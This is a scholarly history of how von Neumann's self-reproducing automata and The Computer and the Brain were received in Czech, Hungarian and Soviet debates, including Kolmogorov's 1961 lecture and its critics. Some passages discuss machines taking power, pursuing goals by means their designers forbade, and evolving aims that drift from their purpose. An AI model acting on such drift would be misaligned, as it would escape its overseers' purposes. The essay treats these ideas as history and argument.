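The best-documented case of a theory spreading through translation and retelling is Czech. Kopřiva presented his 1962 article as a survey of what recognised scientists had said about automata and the brain, with no ideas of his own. He attributes Turing's essay and von Neumann's lecture to a single book and mentions Yanovskaya's foreword to the Russian translation, so he was almost certainly using the Moscow volume of 1960. His Czech quotations from von Neumann therefore come from a Russian translation of an English lecture.

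Kopřiva's details fit that source. He runs the constructor before the copier, as the Hixon lecture does, and follows its lettering. He calls the description a "program" and asks readers to picture A as an automatic production line or a whole computer-controlled factory. He keeps the warning that genes give only general guidance, not a full description, and explains that a change affecting only the additional machine can produce "mutants" that still reproduce.

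Kopřiva's passage on the complexity threshold omits von Neumann's "probably". He writes that a minimum level exists above which the tendency to degenerate no longer prevails. He also credits von Neumann with partly quantitative results on complexity, which makes the threshold sound better established than it was. Shannon's 1958 summary has the same fault, but Kopřiva could easily have made the change himself while condensing the lecture.

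Kopřiva's article, the first Czech account confirmed so far, presented self-reproduction as a sound theoretical result, but he did not expect anyone to build a self-reproducing machine soon. He wrote that existing computers were monstrous in size and energy consumption compared with living organisms, and that a single error could ruin a calculation, whereas an organism keeps working and repairs itself later. At the start of the article, he dismissed talk of automata ruling or exterminating people as a product of the sensational Western press, which he accused of serving the capitalist side in an ideological struggle.

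Kopřiva also dates Turing's proof that one machine can imitate any other to 1927, about a decade too early. A later Czech article with the same date would very likely have taken it from him.

Six years later, Czech readers got a much fuller account in *Reprodukující se automaty* ("Reproducing Automata"; Wünsch, 1968), published in the issue of *Kybernetika* after Wünsch's review. It set out the logic of the design and the cellular version. It also listed two other versions von Neumann had considered besides the floating parts and the grid of 29-state cells. In one, the cells would behave like idealised neurons, and in the other, differential equations would replace the separate steps. Nobody worked out either in full. Wünsch considered "reproduction" a more suitable term than "self-reproduction".

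Wünsch had just reviewed the 1966 book, yet in his article he labelled the machines with the letters used in the Hixon lecture. The Hixon lettering alone therefore does not prove that an author had not read the later book.

### The earliest year in each language

These dates cover only the theory of self-reproduction, so they exclude the German and Hungarian editions of *The Computer and the Brain*.

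| Language | Von Neumann's own text | Another author's account |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1951 | 1955 (Kemeny) |
| Russian | 1960 | none confirmed before 1960 |
| Czech | none confirmed | 1962 (Kopřiva) |
| French | 1996 | none confirmed |
| Hungarian | 2003 at the latest, perhaps 1965 | probably 1972, perhaps 1958 (Tarján) |
| German | none confirmed | none confirmed |
| Polish, Slovak, Italian, Japanese, Chinese | none confirmed | none confirmed |

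Despite the gaps in the table, Germans and Poles who read English could learn the theory from the sources in the first row. Many scientists in the Soviet bloc also read Russian, and Kopřiva's case suggests that 1960 is the more realistic date for them. If an author read neither English nor Russian and did not write in French or Hungarian, a claim that the author's ideas came directly from von Neumann's writings needs a translation that nobody has yet produced.

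The dates for accounts in Hungarian by other authors are based on two articles by Rezső Tarján. He wrote about von Neumann's work on electronic computers in the mathematical journal *Matematikai Lapok* in 1958, and about his theory of automata in 1972. Tarján's own book on cybernetics was published by Gondolat in 1964, the year *A számológép és az agy* also appeared. Judging by the articles' titles, he would have discussed self-reproduction in the second, though he may have mentioned it in the first. If he did, Hungarians could have read about the self-reproducing automaton in their own language a year after von Neumann's death.

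## The comparison of computer and brain, and its Hungarian readers

The 1964 Hungarian edition of *The Computer and the Brain* (von Neumann, 1958), *A számológép és az agy*, gave readers von Neumann's last thoughts on how far a computer resembles a nervous system. The book first describes the computers of the mid-1950s and then compares the brain with them. Much of the second half is about where the comparison fails.

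### Neurons beside vacuum tubes and transistors

A nerve pulse is either present or absent, like the binary digits 1 and 0, and a neuron sends one only when it receives a suitable combination of pulses from other neurons. A neuron that needs pulses from two neighbours at once performs the logical operation "and", while one that needs a pulse from either performs "or". For this reason von Neumann called the nervous system "prima facie digital", or digital at first sight. He then compared the neuron with the vacuum tube and the transistor.

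| | Neuron or brain | Component or computer of the 1950s |
|---|---|---|
| Response time, with recovery | about 10⁻² seconds | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷ seconds |
| Space per unit | 10⁻⁷ cm³ | 10 to 100 cm³ (transistor) |
| Power per unit | 10⁻⁹ watts | 0.1 watts (transistor), 5 to 10 watts (tube) |
| Number of units | 10¹⁰ | 3,000 to 30,000 |
| Memory | 2.8 × 10²⁰ bits, a rough estimate | 10⁵ to 10⁶ bits |
| Precision | 2 to 3 decimal places | 10 to 12 decimal places |

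A pulse crosses a synapse, the junction between two neurons, in a few ten-thousandths of a second, but the cell then needs about 0.015 seconds before it can respond normally again. Von Neumann preferred the longer figure as the neuron's response time, which made artificial components 10⁴ to 10⁵ times faster than neurons. But the artificial components needed 10⁸ to 10⁹ times as much space and power. Dividing the space factor by the speed factor, he estimated that living tissue could perform about 10,000 times as many elementary operations as the same volume of transistors in the same time.

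He expected an efficient brain to do many things at once, because its units are small and slow, and an efficient computer to do them one after another, because its units are bulky and fast. The two arrangements are not freely interchangeable, because a step that uses an earlier result has to wait for it, and a machine that does parallel work in sequence needs extra memory for the intermediate results. The figure of 10,000 therefore holds only for work that splits into independent parts.

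The comparison of sizes is the most outdated. In a foreword to the 2000 edition, the philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland observed that microchips had eliminated the neuron's size advantage, at least on a flat surface, and that desktop computers had increased the machine's speed advantage to a factor of about 10⁷.

To estimate the brain's memory capacity, von Neumann assumed that each of 10¹⁰ nerve cells takes in 14 bits a second for 60 years, or about 2 × 10⁹ seconds, and that nothing is ever truly erased. Multiplying these numbers gives 2.8 × 10²⁰ bits. Counting every nerve cell as a receptor and allowing no forgetting both push the figure up. In a foreword to the 2012 edition, the American inventor Ray Kurzweil objected that people remember only a small fraction of their experience, and as general patterns rather than as a recording.

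Von Neumann offered the number only as a rough guide and admitted that nobody knew where the memory was. Use might change a neuron's threshold (the number of pulses it needs before it responds) or the connections between neurons. Genes were another possible store. He thought it unlikely that the brain relied mainly on loops of neurons that keep stimulating each other, because the equivalent in computers needed many components to store little. ENIAC had 22,000 vacuum tubes, and its fast memory held a few dozen ten-digit numbers.

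### Precision and the brain's own language

Von Neumann explained why computers of the 1950s worked to ten or twelve decimal places when engineers' data are seldom accurate to more than three or four. The extra places are needed mainly because later steps magnify earlier errors. If each step enlarges the error by 5 per cent, 425 steps multiply it by 10⁹, which moves it from the twelfth decimal place to the third. The accumulation of random errors is a much smaller problem. Over N operations they add up to only about √N times a single error, so a twelve-place machine would need some 10¹⁸ operations before the total reached one part in a thousand, and the longest calculations of the day had about 10¹⁰.

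The brain is far less precise than this. Nerves signal the strength of a stimulus by the frequency of their pulses, usually between 50 and 200 a second, and von Neumann thought this gave two or three decimal places at most. No known computer could do useful work at that level of precision. In his view the brain had traded arithmetical precision for reliability, because a lost or extra pulse hardly alters a frequency, whereas one wrong digit can make a binary number wildly wrong.

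He concluded that the brain cannot run long chains of steps that each depend on the one before, since errors would ruin the result. The retina, for example, reorganises an image in only three successive synapses. At the end of the book, this led him to the view that logic and mathematics in their familiar form are products of history, like Greek and Sanskrit. When people do mathematics, they may be using a secondary language that runs on top of the brain's primary one, much as a programmer can make one computer obey instructions written for another. He argued that the primary language, whatever it is, must differ considerably from mathematics.

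This argument is stronger on what the brain does not do than on what it does. Imprecise signals rule out long numerical calculations of the kind a 1950s computer performed. He suggested that the brain's code might use relations between the pulse trains in different nerve fibres, but he had no evidence for this. The conclusion about short chains also assumes that errors grow, and a process that corrected its errors as it went could run for longer.

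The book already contains much of the usual objection to it, that the brain is not digital. Von Neumann pointed out that a neuron may have hundreds of synapses, and that its response may depend on where pulses arrive as well as how many there are. He also noted that pulses count as simultaneous if they arrive within a vaguely bounded period, that a fatigued neuron needs a stronger stimulus, and that some optic nerve fibres respond to changes in light regardless of its level. He thought a proper count of the brain's active units might have to include synapses, which would raise the total by a factor of 10 to 100.

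Von Neumann also described processes that alternate between digital and analogue (continuous) stages. Nerve pulses make a muscle contract, and receptors sense the contraction and send out new pulses. Genes are digital in his account, but they act through chemicals whose effects are continuous. He still judged the nervous system to be "probably" digital in the main. A critic who points to its chemistry therefore disagrees with him about how much of it is digital. Denying that the brain computes at all is a much larger disagreement, because he regarded the nervous system as a computing machine in the proper sense.

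### Reliable wholes from unreliable parts

Von Neumann's lectures of January 1952 treat error correction as a problem in circuit design, but his interest in it came partly from a puzzle about the brain. The American neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch recalled in *The Stability of Biological Systems* that von Neumann used to ask how he could drink three glasses of whiskey, enough to change the thresholds of his neurons, and still think, speak and walk.

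Majority voting is the simplest way to make a reliable whole from unreliable parts. Suppose a part answers yes or no and is wrong 10 per cent of the time. An engineer gives the same question to three copies, and a voter passes on the answer that at least two of them give. Exactly two copies fail with probability 3 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.027, and all three fail with probability 0.001, so the majority is wrong 2.8 per cent of the time. With five copies, the figure drops to about 0.9 per cent.

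The copies must fail independently, because voting does not help if one power surge disrupts all three. Each copy must also be right more than half the time. If each of the three is wrong 60 per cent of the time, the majority is wrong about 65 per cent of the time.

The voter can fail too. In the example above, a voter that is wrong 10 per cent of the time raises the final error to 12.2 per cent, which is worse than using a single part with no voter. R. E. Lyons analysed this arrangement for computers under the name triple-modular redundancy and set out to measure the effect of imperfect voting circuits. Lyons credited the idea to von Neumann, who, according to Lyons, called the voter a "majority organ".

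Von Neumann used bundles of wires to avoid relying on a single voter. In simplified form, many voters work side by side, each sampling three wires from one bundle and feeding one wire of the next, so a faulty voter spoils only one wire. If the voters are wrong 10 per cent of the time, repeated rounds hold the share of wrong wires at about 14.6 per cent, as long as the bundle is large and the errors stay independent. Most wires still carry the right value, so the message can still be read. If the voters are wrong one time in six or more, the share drifts towards half and the message is lost.

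In a lecture on von Neumann's paper, Leverentz and Thomas (2018) summarise its result as showing that enough redundancy can drive the probability of error to zero. This is true only if the parts are reliable enough to begin with, and Shannon's figures show how much redundancy it can take. According to McCulloch's *Reliable Systems Using Unreliable Units*, von Neumann was unhappy with the result because it required better neurons than he could expect in a real brain. He had shown that reliable circuits can be built from faulty parts, but he had not explained how his own brain kept working after he drank whiskey.

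Gács (1986) argued that reliable computing with unreliable components has to be massively parallel, because stored information decays everywhere and the machine must keep restoring it. Von Neumann had expected brains to be parallel for a different reason: neurons are small and slow.

### The debate in Budapest before the translation

Hungarians were discussing computers in similar terms before the book existed. On 31 May 1956 Rezső Tarján lectured to two sections of the Academy of Sciences on the future of fast computers. In *A gyorsműködésű automatikus számológépek fejlődési iránya*, he compared analogue with digital machines and, like von Neumann, preferred digital ones for their much greater precision. In what he called a cybernetic simile, he said that an analogue machine reacts only to the stimulus of the moment, while a digital machine has a memory, so its earlier "experiences" also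 affect its behaviour.

Tarján thought reliability mattered most, since one faulty element could make a long calculation wrong. He calculated that vacuum tubes did about a hundred times as much useful work as relays over the same operating time, and he looked to transistors and small magnetic rings to replace the tubes. He sought reliability through better components, whereas von Neumann had asked what could be done with unreliable ones. The overlap between the two men's ideas is not evidence that Tarján drew on *The Computer and the Brain*, which came out two years later, since anyone building computers in 1956 knew that analogue machines were imprecise and that tubes failed.

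The philosophers debated whether such machines could replace people. Svetlana Benedikt joined the debate in 1961 with *A kibernetika néhány filozófiai problémájáról* ("On Some Philosophical Problems of Cybernetics"), published in *Magyar Filozófiai Szemle*, the Hungarian philosophical review. She defended cybernetics as support for Marxist materialism, because it explained some mental processes without anything supernatural. She noted with some relish that the Church was dropping its resistance, and that the archbishop of Milan had blessed the computers used to study sacred texts.

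She credited machines with considerable abilities. She described computers in American steelworks that monitored a skilled crew running a furnace for several months and then ran it alone, and she reported that Wiener had told a Budapest audience about a draughts program that beat the person who had taught it. She accepted that no one could yet name a specific brain function that machines would never perform.

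Benedikt nevertheless held that no machine could replace the brain as a whole. Her argument relied on "reflection", the Marxist term for how matter registers and responds to its surroundings, with human thought as its highest form. She argued that a computer reflects only the features of the world that its program covers, and that no programmer can list them all because there are infinitely many. She thought the brain, by contrast, could in principle respond to anything that reaches the senses. The argument is weak because it assumes that a program must list events one by one, yet in her own furnace example a machine works out rules that its programmer did not know.

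Benedikt was less cautious than von Neumann about treating the neuron as digital. She described it as having two states and obeying an all-or-nothing law, and the only difference she noted from a computer element was that just one of the neuron's states is stable. She left out fatigue, the position of synapses and the alternation of digital and analogue stages. She still rejected the electronic brain, because of her beliefs about matter and thought.

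The warning about machines in her article comes from P. E. Cleator's *The Robot Era*, a British book that predicted learning machines would become conscious, take power and destroy humanity. She replied that a learning machine may find its own methods, but people always set its goal. Someone could build a machine to attack humanity, she wrote, but it could not turn against its own designer, "provided there are no errors in the program". She concluded that the danger lay in who owned the machines, and that talk of a machine revolt served to distract workers in capitalist countries from communism.

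She concedes a great deal with her proviso about errors. Programs do contain errors, and a machine can also pursue its assigned goal by means its designer would have forbidden. Von Neumann based his 1952 lectures on the premise that faults are normal.

The Hungarian philosopher argued with Wiener, Cleator and the British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby, but not with von Neumann. She cited Ashby's controversial proposal for a machine more intelligent than its designer from his chapter in *Avtomaty*, the Moscow translation of *Automata Studies*. The same volume included von Neumann's work on reliability, so she could have seen that in Russian as well.

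### The book as philosophy

When the translation appeared three years later, its publisher, Gondolat, was also publishing Niels Bohr's essays on atomic physics and human knowledge. Székely reviewed the von Neumann translation and Tarján's *Kibernetika*. In the philosophical review, Székely (1964) also wrote seven pages on Mortimer Taube's *Computers and Common Sense*, an American book subtitled "The Myth of Thinking Machines". Székely was therefore following the argument over machine thought from several sides. The titles alone don't show which side he took, but they suggest that Hungarians first discussed von Neumann's book in connection with the nature of thought.

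No review of the book from Germany or Poland has come to light, so there is little basis for a comparison with either country. The German translation's repeated editions show that it had readers, but not what they thought of it. The book's subject still interested scholars publishing in Germany in 2018, when a Bielefeld volume on the design of behaviour included a chapter in English by Peters (2018), *The Computer Never Was a Brain*. The chapter is a historian's response six decades later, not evidence of what readers thought in the 1960s.

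### A native son

By the centenary of his birth in 2003, Hungarians were presenting von Neumann chiefly as a founder of modern computing who came from Budapest. Hungary's computer science society is named after him, the Neumann János Számítógép-tudományi Társaság. The society, schools, civil organisations and the government all declared a Neumann year. Győző Kovács wrote in the preface to a centenary book, *Ki volt igazából Neumann János?* ("Who Was John von Neumann Really?") by Dávid, Forgó and colleagues, that the aim was for people all over the world to remember that this great mathematician had once lived "among us".

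Kovács credited von Neumann with three lasting achievements in computing: the stored program, the 1945 report on the EDVAC and the computer he built at Princeton, which Kovács called the direct grandfather of all modern machines. Kovács added that Konrad Zuse had used the stored-program principle in Germany at about the same time. He gave *The Computer and the Brain* one sentence, saying that even medicine profited from it, though some people doubt this.

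Ropolyi, who edited von Neumann's selected writings, was more interested in how von Neumann thought. In his foreword to the enlarged selection, he treats the comparison of brain and computer as one example of von Neumann's lifelong habit of comparing different things. He connects this habit with von Neumann's love of jokes, which also depend on jumping quickly from one context to another. He reports that people often call von Neumann a "man of the future", and attributes this to von Neumann's memory, speed and skill at finding the logic of a new field.

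Ropolyi sees von Neumann as someone who looked for rational ways to help humanity survive. He considers von Neumann's 1946 statement to a US Senate committee topical again because it defends scientists' freedom to choose their subjects and publish their results.

The selection contains a warning, in the essay *Túlélhetjük-e a technikát?* ("Can We Survive Technology?"), first published in English in 1955. The editor placed it in the part on technology and society, separately from *The Computer and the Brain*, and describes it as one of von Neumann's most read works in recent years. Gábor Etesi's review *A haladás ellen nincs orvosság* (2024) takes its title from the essay's best-known line, "For progress there is no cure".

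Etesi credits von Neumann with sensing the dangers of overpopulation, environmental destruction and climate change, and lists the essay with books by Wiener and the Polish writer Stanisław Lem. He mentions nuclear weapons and, in passing, computers "at the gate" of global artificial intelligence. But he sees industry and consumer appetite as the things that have got out of control, and he directs most of his anger at plastic waste, mass tourism, car makers who falsified emissions data and consumers who enjoy it all.

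## The Soviet debate on whether machines can reproduce and improve

On 6 April 1961, the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov gave a lecture at Moscow State University, "Automata and Life", in which he asked whether machines could reproduce themselves and whether their descendants could be better than the first ones. Kolmogorov (1903–1987) had given probability theory its modern axioms, and his reputation made the questions hard to ignore. He and the philosophers who answered him all argued as materialists, but they disagreed about whether a materialist has to accept that a machine could be alive.

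Soviet Marxism made this a delicate subject. In *Stanovlenie informatiki v Rossii* (1998), Dmitri Pospelov explains that official philosophy taught that "higher" forms of matter could not be reduced to "lower" ones, so animals obey laws not found in physics, and societies obey laws not found in biology. Wiener had used the same schemes to describe animals, machines and economies, so the authorities kept his *Cybernetics* in restricted library collections. A Russian translation came out only in 1958, ten years after the original.

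### How the lecture reached print

The list of Kolmogorov's works on math.ru dates the duplicated theses of the lecture to 1 March 1961, five weeks before he spoke. He had prepared the lecture for staff and graduate students in mathematics and mechanics, but it became a public event. His colleague N. G. Rychkova wrote a popular account, which the magazine *Tekhnika – molodezhi* ("Technology for Youth") printed in October and November. Kolmogorov vouched for its substance, though he said some of the wording, and therefore some shades of meaning, were Rychkova's.

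Before Rychkova's account appeared, Aksel Berg, the admiral and radio engineer who headed the Academy of Sciences' council on cybernetics, asked Kolmogorov about it. Kolmogorov replied that he expected his theses to cause great disputes. He thought the theses themselves had caused the alarm, not any defect in the account. He promised to defend them in a more serious publication, and said the editors would listen to Mstislav Keldysh, the president of the Academy, if Keldysh found it unacceptable to print the popular version first.

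Kolmogorov sent a copy to Berg's deputy, the mathematician Aleksei Lyapunov, and wondered in an accompanying note whether he should have included his fourth thesis, that cybernetics had achieved much less than popular books and articles suggested. He had meant the thesis for discussion among cyberneticists, and presumably did not want officials to use it against the field.

Berg did not share his view of machines. He wrote in 1962 that they "do not think and never will", because only the living nerve cells of a human brain can think. Berg, Kolman and Pekelis nevertheless reprinted the lecture, with several replies, in *Cybernetics Expected and Cybernetics Unexpected* (1968). The US Army commissioned an English translation two years later.

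### Kolmogorov's argument

Kolmogorov began with questions that people often asked him. Can machines reproduce, and can "progressive evolution" then lead to much better machines? Can they be happy or sad, or want something? Can they set themselves problems that their builders did not give them? He found the first question interesting and thought it hardly intelligent to avoid it by defining a machine as something people make, which would mean that a machine's offspring was not a machine.

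Kolmogorov's first premise concerned the definition of life. Friedrich Engels, Marx's collaborator, had defined life as the mode of existence of "albuminous bodies", meaning proteins. Kolmogorov called this correct as long as people knew only the life that had developed on Earth. In the age of space travel, they might meet beings that had all the important properties of living or thinking things but a different structure. He asked why a highly organised being should not look like a film of mould spread over rocks. A definition that covered such beings would have to describe what they did rather than what they were made of. He proposed a similar test for thought, which would count any system as thinking if one could sensibly discuss current science or literature with it.

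The second premise was that digital machinery is sufficient for life and thought. A system with a very large number of elements, each doing only arithmetic, may have qualities that none of the elements has. Kolmogorov considered the objection that much human activity is continuous, as when a slalom skier follows a smooth curve. He thought the brain most likely produces even the skier's sense of a continuous line by discrete means. To the objection that nerve cells behave partly at random, he replied that engineers can introduce randomness into automata too, although a prepared tape of random numbers stops being random if a machine uses it repeatedly. Like von Neumann in *The Computer and the Brain*, he concluded that organisms mix digital and continuous processes, and that the digital ones matter more in handling information.

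He also tried to say how large a "very large number" is. A number of elements is small if a person can examine every circuit they could form. Three two-way switches have eight combinations of positions, and a lamp may be on or off for each, which gives 2⁸, or 256, possible circuits. With five switches there are 2³², or 4,294,967,296, so five is no longer a small number for a person.

| Size of number | What is still practicable | For a person | For a machine |
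|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Examining every circuit of that many elements | 3 | 10 |
| Medium | Examining every element, but not every circuit | 1,000 | 10¹⁰ |
| Large | Only devising a system of labels for the elements | 10¹⁰⁰ | 10 to the power 10¹⁰ |

Kolmogorov concluded that problems solvable only by searching through a large number of cases will remain beyond any machine, however far technology advances. For his question about improvement, this means that a line of machines could not get better by trying every possible design. It would have to find good designs by examining a tiny share of them, as evolution does.

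The third premise was a reply to an argument from mathematical logic. Kurt Gödel had shown in 1931 that any sufficiently rich and consistent formal system contains questions it cannot settle. Some critics inferred that machines, which follow formal rules, have a limit that people do not. Kolmogorov replied that this argument compares a real machine with an imaginary person who can answer any question and calculate without end. He joked that to reach that condition, humanity would have to settle among the stars, calculate in infinite space and pass its calculations on to its descendants.

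From these premises Kolmogorov concluded that nothing in principle prevents people from creating artificial beings that live, reproduce, evolve and think. This conclusion depends mainly on his definition of life. Someone who holds that only protein can live may accept everything he said about digital machines and the limits of algorithms and still reject it. He acknowledged this in his third thesis, that artificial life must be possible *if* people define life by function.

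The argument also removes objections without showing how a machine would copy itself. Von Neumann's Hixon lecture, which explained how one could, had come out in Russian in Moscow the year before, but Kolmogorov did not use it.

He was much more skeptical about existing machines. He described a program that composed tunes from about 70 stored songs by taking four notes, finding the same four in another song, and copying the note that came next. If the program looked for seven matching notes, it would reproduce a whole song, because two songs rarely share seven notes in a row. He mocked a published claim that changing the number of notes would make such a machine switch to jazz.

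### Crystals and the origin of purposes

Many cyberneticists defined their subject as the study of systems with a purpose. Kolmogorov thought this too narrow for anyone who wanted to know how such systems arise. He argued that cybernetics should explain how ordinary cause and effect can produce something we can describe as acting "rationally", for instance by protecting itself or helping itself to reproduce.

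Kolmogorov's example of an intermediate form was a crystal. A seed crystal grows when placed in a suitable uncrystallised medium, but it has no distinguishable organs. He thought such forms were bound to exist. Von Neumann had wanted to exclude crystals, but Kolmogorov put them on a scale between inert matter and purposeful systems, which leaves no sharp boundary for a machine to cross.

He then turned to heredity, whose mechanism, biologists say, serves to recreate a form of life and to allow variation and progress. Kolmogorov asked who but the system itself could have given it the purpose of developing by eliminating unsuitable copies and reproducing better ones. He added that anyone who imitates life with automata must remember that aims change during evolution. This is his most important point about machines that reproduce and improve, because it suggests that their aims need not remain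 those of their designers.

### Does life need living matter?

The philosopher Arnošt Kolman, a member of the Czechoslovak Academy of Sciences and an editor of the 1968 volume, wrote the fullest Marxist reply. He had publicly defended cybernetics in November 1954, but he objected to treating people and machines as the same kind of thing. He traced that idea to *Man a Machine*, an eighteenth-century book by the French physician Julien Offray de La Mettrie.

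Kolman relied on the Marxist principle that a gradual change in quantity can lead to an abrupt change in quality. He argued that living matter obeys the laws of physics and chemistry, but that the leap from non-living to living matter brought new, biological laws. Cybernetics studies only quantities, order and structure, so it can find what a machine and an organism have in common and still miss what makes the organism alive. Kolmogorov had drawn on the same principle when he said that many simple elements can acquire new qualities. The principle could not settle their disagreement, because it does not specify which combinations of elements produce the leap.

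Kolman conceded that Engels's definition of life had become too narrow and that a definition should refer to functions, including growth, self-reproduction and the exchange of matter and energy with the surroundings. He expected engineers to soon build devices that modelled these functions, but he denied that the devices would be alive. If their builders used protein and living cells, he wrote, the devices would work on "a living basis" and differ fundamentally from computers.

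These claims are difficult to reconcile, because if functions define life, a device that really performed them should count as living, whatever its material. Kolman could reply that a model of metabolism does not metabolise, just as a drawing of a fire does not burn. This would be a good answer to a computer simulation of reproduction, but not to a machine that gathered materials and built another machine, because that machine would actually have reproduced.

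In the same volume by Berg and colleagues, the biologist K. Trincher argued on physical grounds that machines could not sustain themselves over generations. Every machine wears out as it works, including the parts that hold its program. It can take raw materials from its surroundings but not a fresh copy of the program. A machine that built new parts, and even new programming devices, would therefore be following instructions that had been decaying since its first cycle of operation. Living things, by contrast, maintain themselves over many generations and become more complex.

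The decay Trincher described is a serious problem for any self-reproducing automaton, since errors in its description would pass to its offspring. But he compared a single machine with a population of organisms, and a single animal also wears out and dies. Populations survive because badly damaged descendants leave fewer offspring, and the same selection could help a population of reproducing machines. Von Neumann's lectures on unreliable components had also shown how redundancy can keep a message intact when individual parts fail.

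Trincher went further and claimed that no machine could reproduce metabolism because it contradicts the second law of thermodynamics. This is mistaken because the law rules out a decrease in disorder only in isolated systems, and organisms take in food and release heat and waste.

### What the engineers objected to

Ivan Artobolevsky, an authority on the theory of mechanisms, and the engineer A. E. Kobrinsky replied to Kolmogorov in *Tekhnika – molodezhi* in February 1962. They complained that he had never defined a full-fledged living being, and offered their own definition. They wrote that such a being cries at the age of one for unexplained reasons, asks wise and senseless questions between three and five, and at fifteen sometimes washes its neck without a reminder. An artificial being would qualify if it could spend its whole life in human society with the same rights as everyone else,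 working, thinking and resting as others do.

The test is funny, but it defines a person. A cat would fail it, as would the intelligent mould that Kolmogorov had imagined. Artobolevsky and Kobrinsky argued more soundly when they wrote as engineers.

They quoted his description of how a mathematician works, in which a desire to investigate "apparently" arises and "some kind of" idea then comes from an unknown source. Nobody can build a machine from such a specification. They compared it to a plan for a pill that would replace all food, whose inventor hasn't yet decided what the pill contains, where its taste comes from or who will test it, but already proposes an automaton to manufacture it.

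Their example of a machine tool is relevant to reproduction, although they did not use it that way. A computer can calculate the dimensions of a part to any number of decimal places, but the tool that cuts the part is accurate to only one or two decimal places of a millimetre, because metal bends, heats up and wears, and joints have play in them. To gain one more place, the controller would need information about elasticity, chemistry, heat treatment and the design of machine tools. A machine that made its own successors would face this problem in every generation, since it would have to produce parts as accurate as its own. Von Neumann avoided the problem by supplying his automaton with finished parts.

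Artobolevsky and Kobrinsky also argued from the history of technology. Aircraft do not fly like birds, dough mixers do not knead like bakers, and the first locomotives with legs were failures. In their view, the more complex technology becomes, the less it resembles the organism that used to do the work. They had no doubt that people would build thinking machines, and they expected these to follow the same pattern. They predicted that as people learn more about themselves and put more human-like features into automata, they will be able to state the remaining differences more precisely, and these differences will become more essential.

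This is a strong argument against expecting a machine to become a copy of a person, but it does not show that a machine cannot reproduce or think in its own way. Kolmogorov had said he was interested in new forms of life that might not resemble ours at all.

### Purposes set by people

In the preface to the 1968 volume, Berg, Kolman and the science writer Viktor Pekelis wrote that cybernetic devices do everything they do because people built them with a particular purpose. They said this was also true of a machine that writes its own program, finds a shorter method than the one it started with, or refuses to solve a badly formulated problem. They extended the claim to the "almost fantastic case" in which machines reproduce themselves or build more modern versions. They did not deny that this might happen, but they did not think it would make the machines independent.

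Kolman supported this by quoting Kolmogorov himself, who had ended his article on cybernetics in the *Great Soviet Encyclopedia* by saying that machines perform only auxiliary operations, for purposes that people set. Kolman thought the statement was still as valid as ever. He wrote that if a machine can reproduce and improve, it can do so because its designer gave it these abilities.

The claim is plausible for the first machine in a line. A designer who builds a self-reproducing automaton and gives it a pump to operate has chosen its purpose. But suppose that copying errors alter later machines, and that those which spend less time pumping produce more offspring. After many generations, most of the machines may hardly pump. People would still have started the process, but its results would no longer serve their purpose. The editors' argument explains where a machine's abilities come from,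 but not what its descendants will do with them. Kolmogorov's remark that aims change in evolution already implied this objection, but none of the three editors discussed it.

### A verdict from Prague

Czech readers could follow the dispute almost immediately. A translation of Kolmogorov's lecture appeared in Prague in 1962 as an appendix to a Soviet book on machines and thought. The philosopher Ladislav Tondl reviewed the arguments in *K diskusi o perspektivách kybernetiky* (1963), published in a Czech journal of mathematics, physics and astronomy. He called Kolmogorov a representative of extreme optimism and noted that Kolmogorov had once been sceptical about cybernetics.

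Tondl mainly argued that the two sides were not really contradicting each other, because Kolmogorov was talking about functions, while Artobolevsky and Kobrinsky were talking about the substrate, the material and process that carry a function out. An artificial kidney has the properties of a natural kidney if it can replace one during an operation with minimal risk, even though its shape is different. Tondl included "ability to reproduce" among the phrases that are ambiguous in this way. Von Neumann's automaton reproduces if reproduction requires only a working copy at the end, but not if it requires cells to grow and divide.

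He had reservations about both positions. The engineers assumed that technology would continue to rely mainly on physics, but future machines might use biochemical processes and so come closer to organisms in material as well. Against Kolmogorov, he doubted that one can always define a property by function alone. He also questioned Kolmogorov's confidence that science would find exact definitions of will, thought and emotion. Chemists never found an exact definition of phlogiston, the substance once supposed to escape from burning things, because they abandoned the idea. Some of our words for mental life may also be abandoned, or may turn out to cover several unrelated processes.

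Tondl sided with Kolmogorov on the limits of algorithms. He argued that neither a machine nor a person can solve a problem that no algorithm can solve, and that a machine can imitate a person's use of trial and error. He also rejected a Soviet book's claim that the brain exceeds any machine because it has infinitely many properties. He pointed out that, in the sense in which the brain has infinitely many properties, so does every material object. He compared such faith in human powers with the belief that the Earth is at the centre of the universe. Benedikt's case against the electronic brain had relied on a similar appeal to infinity.

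Tondl thought the greatest obstacle was ignorance of life and thought. Engineers knew exactly which logical operations a computer performs, but nobody could describe as precisely what people do when they think or want something. He was therefore more cautious than Kolmogorov, though he set no limit in principle. This also explains why he was scathing, as Kolmogorov had been, about plans to turn medicine into a branch of control engineering.

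### Improvement in a textbook

Viktor Glushkov, who led cybernetics research in Kiev, presented the self-improvement of machines as a mathematical subject. His textbook, published in English as *Introduction to Cybernetics* (Glushkov, 1964), grew out of courses he gave between 1959 and 1962. Its chapter on self-organising systems covers perceptrons, simple devices that learn to recognise patterns, and includes a section on how to measure an automaton's self-organisation and self-improvement. The next chapter shows how to program a simplified model of biological evolution.

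Glushkov does not mention self-reproduction in his foreword or section headings. There he connects improvement with training, in which a single automaton changes its behaviour in response to experience, and with evolution as a process that a computer can simulate. Kolmogorov had asked about improvement from one generation of machines to the next, which requires a machine that builds another. Glushkov thus made the improvement half of that question precise enough to teach to engineers. His book ends with the automation of mathematical proofs and theories, another activity that many of Kolmogorov's opponents regarded as distinctively human.

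### Did Kolmogorov draw on von Neumann?

Kolmogorov almost certainly had access to von Neumann's design. In the lecture he refers to Turing's "book", *Can a Machine Think?*, the title of the Moscow volume that also contained von Neumann's Hixon lecture. Unless he knew of the book only from hearsay, he had both texts, though he may not have read von Neumann's.

He does not name von Neumann in the lecture, the theses or the letter to Berg, though the lecture mentions Turing, Engels, the physiologist Ivan Pavlov and two science fiction writers. In the letter he says that his ideas were apparently "not at all new" and that many Soviet colleagues shared them. He may therefore have seen no need to credit anyone for questions common in the field, and a popular magazine was not a place for references anyway.

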